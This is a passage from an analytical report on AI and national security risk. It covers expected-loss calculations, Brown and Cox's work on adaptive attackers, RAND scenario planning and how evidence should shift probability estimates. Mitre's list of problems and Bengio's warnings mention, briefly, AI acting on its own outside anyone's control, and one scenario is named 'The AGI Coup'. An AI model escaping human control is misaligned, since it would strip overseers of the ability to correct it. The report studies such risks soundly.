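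Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and scientists, and none was confident of predicting how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said that leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to technical questions that AI laboratories could help answer. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, since it would give laboratories more influence over security policy, but the questions are directly relevant to the worked example.

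One uncertainty is how much AI will speed up military science. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science if it makes good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers might keep those theories longer. Microsoft's chief executive, by contrast, wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate the stakes with an example about submarines. If AI made research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030, the world would have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The estimate in the sixth section that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years would then be much less reassuring, although the sensors would still have to be built and deployed at sea.

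Experts also disagree about whether more computing power brings steady or sudden gains. In military planning, the gains could be sudden. Suppose a supply route looks attractive until the eighth move, when the enemy cuts it off. A planner who looks seven moves ahead takes the route, while an opponent who looks nine moves ahead can set the trap. Looking slightly further ahead could therefore make a large difference if it is enough to reveal a common trap.

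If AI improves gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader's data centres, because a war would hurt it and it could live with the leader's advantage. If it expects the leader to gain a sudden and decisive advantage, it has more reason to attack first. The speed of progress therefore affects both the duplication scenario and the chance of a war to prevent it.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said in comments for the paper that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb and use it. If he is right, a decisive advantage should be less likely than the AI systems' abilities alone suggest.

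### An adversary who reads the risk assessment

Several methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists have used a formula much like the one above, multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula leaves out connections between these three factors, relies on subjective numbers and can't show how best to divide a budget.

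Scores for separate targets also can't be added together to get their combined risk. For example, if either of two power stations can supply a city, each gets a low score because losing one does little harm, but losing both would black out the city.

Cox also objects to assigning probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how that opponent adapts. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can take into account which buildings engineers have strengthened. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He avoids the two that the defender thinks most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, and the two least likely, because they would probably fail. He chooses the middle one, so his response to the ranking makes it wrong.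 A different attacker might try whichever attack is ranked most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking come true.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can either protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting deaths at either port to 200,000.

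If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B, and the defender should protect B heavily. But he may be able to find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. He would then attack B if it would and A if it wouldn't. In that case, protecting B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000.

The table gives the expected deaths for each defence, calculated from the same figures.

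| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, choosing the option whose worst case is the least bad. Here that means protecting both ports lightly. This leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B if the attacker can't investigate, but 198,000 fewer if he can investigate both.

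Copies of an AI system would make this kind of investigation easy. An adversary could have a thousand copies study each possible target before deciding where to strike, so the defending country should assume that the attacker knows its weak points. Brown and Cox suggest that better information might sometimes reduce the chance of an attack, because an attacker who learned that both possible attacks would fail would make neither. In their example, investigation lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%. The defender is still worse off, because every one of those attacks would succeed, which raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

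Cox instead prefers a model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence. The model of discovery and repair in the fifth section works this way. This approach requires the defender to know what the attacker wants, which may be difficult when the attacker is a secretive state.

The simpler method still has defenders. Government agencies have used probabilistic risk analysis for more than 30 years, as Ezell, Bennett and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. According to Brown and Cox, Ezell's group considers expected damage a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. That is reasonable for seeing which assumptions matter most, as in the worked example, but a target's having the highest score is a poor reason to spend the whole budget on it.

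### Tiny chances and enormous losses

Expected loss can also give strange answers when the possible loss is very large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which a government can compare with other dangers. But if an analyst also counts a million billion people who might live in the future, even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing their existence has an expected loss of a million lives. If the loss is infinite, every chance above zero gives the same infinite answer, so analysts can no longer use the calculation to rank one danger above another.

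Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance by studying AI policy. Someone could also invent an equally tiny chance that the proposed defence would itself cause the disaster, and the two would cancel out. A country assessing the duplication scenario can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying a finite loss, such as a month without electricity or the loss of its independence. The difficulty returns if the adversary's rule could last forever, as Bostrom's idea of a singleton allows.

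False precision is a more ordinary problem, since the figure of 0.003 comes from four guesses. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from about one in 27,000 to one in six. The extremes require all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction. This is more likely than it sounds, because someone who misjudges the speed of AI progress will probably misjudge several steps at once.

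### When is a small chance worth acting on?

Bengio argues that the possible harm is large enough to justify caution and a serious effort to understand and reduce the risks, even if catastrophe is unlikely. He wants major investment in safety research that produces results before laboratories build human-level AI. He also wants governments to start work now on technology for checking compliance with AI treaties, because it will take time to develop and treaties are unlikely to work without it.

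The principle doesn't determine how much to spend, but the worked example can help. Suppose a programme would halve the probability of a $1 trillion loss. With the other three probabilities fixed, it is worth $15 billion multiplied by the chance of a decisive advantage. If the programme costs $100 million, it is worthwhile even when that chance is only 0.01, but at $10 billion it isn't worthwhile even when the chance is 0.5. At $1 billion, it is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 0.07, so in that case more research on decisive advantage could change the decision.

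Brown and Cox point out that information has no value to a decision-maker if it can't change the decision. A government that would install the same software repairs whether the probability was 0.01 or 0.5 doesn't need to wait for experts to agree. Waiting can also be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have led to inaction and created a period of "false stability", in which costly changes seem premature until it is too late to make them.

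### Planning without a probability

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. On the figures in the second section, OpenAI's fleet could have run roughly that many copies in 2025, but the company didn't have a model that good.

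Mitre, who leads RAND's work on global risks, listed five problems that human-level AI could cause:

- A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding flaws that it could disable an enemy's cyber defences in one strike.
- AI could gradually shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it.
- It could teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons.
- It could act on its own, outside anyone's control.
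- The race to build it could make countries less secure and lead to war.

The duplication scenario mainly involves two of Mitre's five problems, the wonder weapon and the shift in power, and he gives no odds for either. He recommends that officials learn what current systems can do, test military uses with enough computing power and with the people who would operate them, and write plans for contingencies such as a Chinese technological surprise. A middle power could plan in the same way for a week without electricity or the sudden loss of an ally's AI model. Such plans cost little compared with a frontier model, but the list doesn't show which of the five problems deserves most of the money.

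Pavel and colleagues, also at RAND, wrote eight scenarios for the arrival of human-level AI and tested them in 26 interviews. They chose scenarios with large effects over the most probable ones. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable.

| | Helps the United States | Helps its adversaries | Weakens both | Development stops |
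|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The Wild Frontier is closest to a world with many possible adversaries. Powerful models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal the weights, or they are cheap to build. States, companies and armed groups all run their own systems, and governments struggle to deal with so many threats at once. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of the technology and decides who else may use it. Its rivals are more than a year behind in building such systems and several years behind in using them. A middle power could be nearly helpless in either world, but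 in The New '90s it would mainly depend on American goodwill.

The scenarios are most useful for the assumptions behind them. The coalition of democracies succeeds partly because defence keeps pace with attack. That assumption looks doubtful for now, because by November 2026 maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. RAND calls this approach assumption-based planning. Planners identify what must be true for a plan to work, then choose "signposts", events that would warn them that an assumption was failing.

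The scenarios are a limited guide to spending. They have no probabilities attached, so a vivid scenario may get more attention than a likely one. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, whose interests may have shaped the list. The outcomes are also about American power, so Kenya or the Netherlands would have to ask different questions about the same scenarios.

### Measures that work in many futures

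In robust decision-making, another RAND approach, analysts test a plan against many possible futures to find those in which it fails. They want a plan that does fairly well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. Other analysts have also planned for a wide range of futures. The five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) include some in which AI's abilities stop improving. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a 2025 workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for every possibility up to AI that far exceeds human ability within five years.

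Software repairs are useful whether or not AI keeps improving. They still protect hospitals from criminals using today's models if progress stops, and they leave the adversary fewer flaws to find if it is fast. A shared frontier model, by contrast, would be valuable mainly if free alternatives were poor. Manual controls for a power grid would help against a cyber attack from any source, with or without AI.

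Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, had already recommended this kind of resilience, arguing that only trying to deny others the technology would not work. They thought AI lacked obvious inputs to control, partly because computing power was widely available. That claim now looks too strong, since four American companies design most of the world's AI chips. But their advice is still sound for a country that has no influence over those companies and can still repair its own water systems.

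Measures that help in many scenarios may still be too weak for the worst one. Fixing software flaws, for example, would not stop a fleet of drones. A country could therefore pay for the cheap measures now and prepare larger ones, such as emergency chip purchases, to use if warning signs appear. This plan works only if the country can act faster than its adversary, which is difficult if AI improves abruptly.

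### When a response creates another risk

A measure can reduce one probability in the worked example but increase another, or create a danger that the example leaves out. Bengio, for instance, thinks racing to build human-level AI could greatly increase the danger to democracy and the chance that AI escapes human control.

The table compares three responses by a country that has a frontier model and wants to protect itself and its allies. All the numbers are invented, and the new danger is assumed to cause the same loss as the original one.

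| Response | Obtains | Runs at scale | Decisive advantage | Uses it | Chance of the scenario | New danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| Race ahead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| Share the model with allies | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Repair software | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.0021 | 0 | 0.0021 |

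In this example, racing halves the adversary's chance of a decisive advantage but makes theft easier, because the laboratories have less time for security. The chance of the original scenario still falls a little, but the total risk rises by half because racing adds a one-in-500 chance of an accident or a preventive war.

Sharing the model also makes theft easier, since more organisations hold it. Sharing reduces the total only if it brings the chance of a decisive advantage below 0.075. If allies were slow to use the model and the chance fell only to 0.08, sharing would do more harm than good.

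People's guesses about decisive advantage also influence which response they prefer. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised a pretend US government during an AI crisis. Those who believed the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. If they overestimated that advantage, they would accept the risks of a race for very little benefit.

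*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study how countries choose to compete over AI. When the model includes risks that grow as development continues, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology, countries may have reason to cooperate. Whether real governments would do so depends on how seriously they take those risks and whether they can check one another's promises.

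### What should change the estimates?

Analysts should change an estimate more when an observation would be much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose they put the chance of a decisive advantage at 0.1, then learn that an adversary has taken an AI-designed weapon from first sketch to mass production in months. If they would be four times as likely to see this if the adversary were heading for a decisive advantage as if it were not, the chance should rise to about 0.31. The overall probability in the worked example would rise from 0.003 to about 0.009.

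| Probability | Evidence that should raise it | Evidence that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains the system | A confirmed theft of frontier weights; open-weight models less than four months behind | Outside tests showing that laboratories can resist top state hackers; developers publishing fewer strong models |
| Runs it at scale | Large new data centres under the adversary's control; rapid falls in the cost of running the best models | New abilities that need far more computing per task; tighter limits on renting chips abroad |
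| Gains a decisive advantage | A sudden jump in ability that rivals can't match; sensors that reliably track submarines; a growing backlog of unrepaired flaws | Most serious flaws repaired within days; target countries running comparable models; long delays between design and production |
| Uses it against others | Attacks on power grids during political disputes; allies withdrawing promises of help | Inspections that rivals accept; a failed attack that brought heavy retaliation |

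Some evidence raises one probability while lowering another. A strong open-weight model, for example, would raise the chance of obtaining the system but lower the chance of a decisive advantage, so an analyst who adjusts only the first estimate will exaggerate the danger.

Pruet and colleagues propose two measurements that would help analysts estimate the chance that a country could run a system at scale. "National Inference Compute" would measure how many tokens of a given quality a country can produce in a given time. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would measure how long its government would need to take over that capacity in an emergency. A country with ten million privately owned chips and no plan for using them might be less dangerous in the first week of a crisis than one with a million chips already connected to its armed forces.
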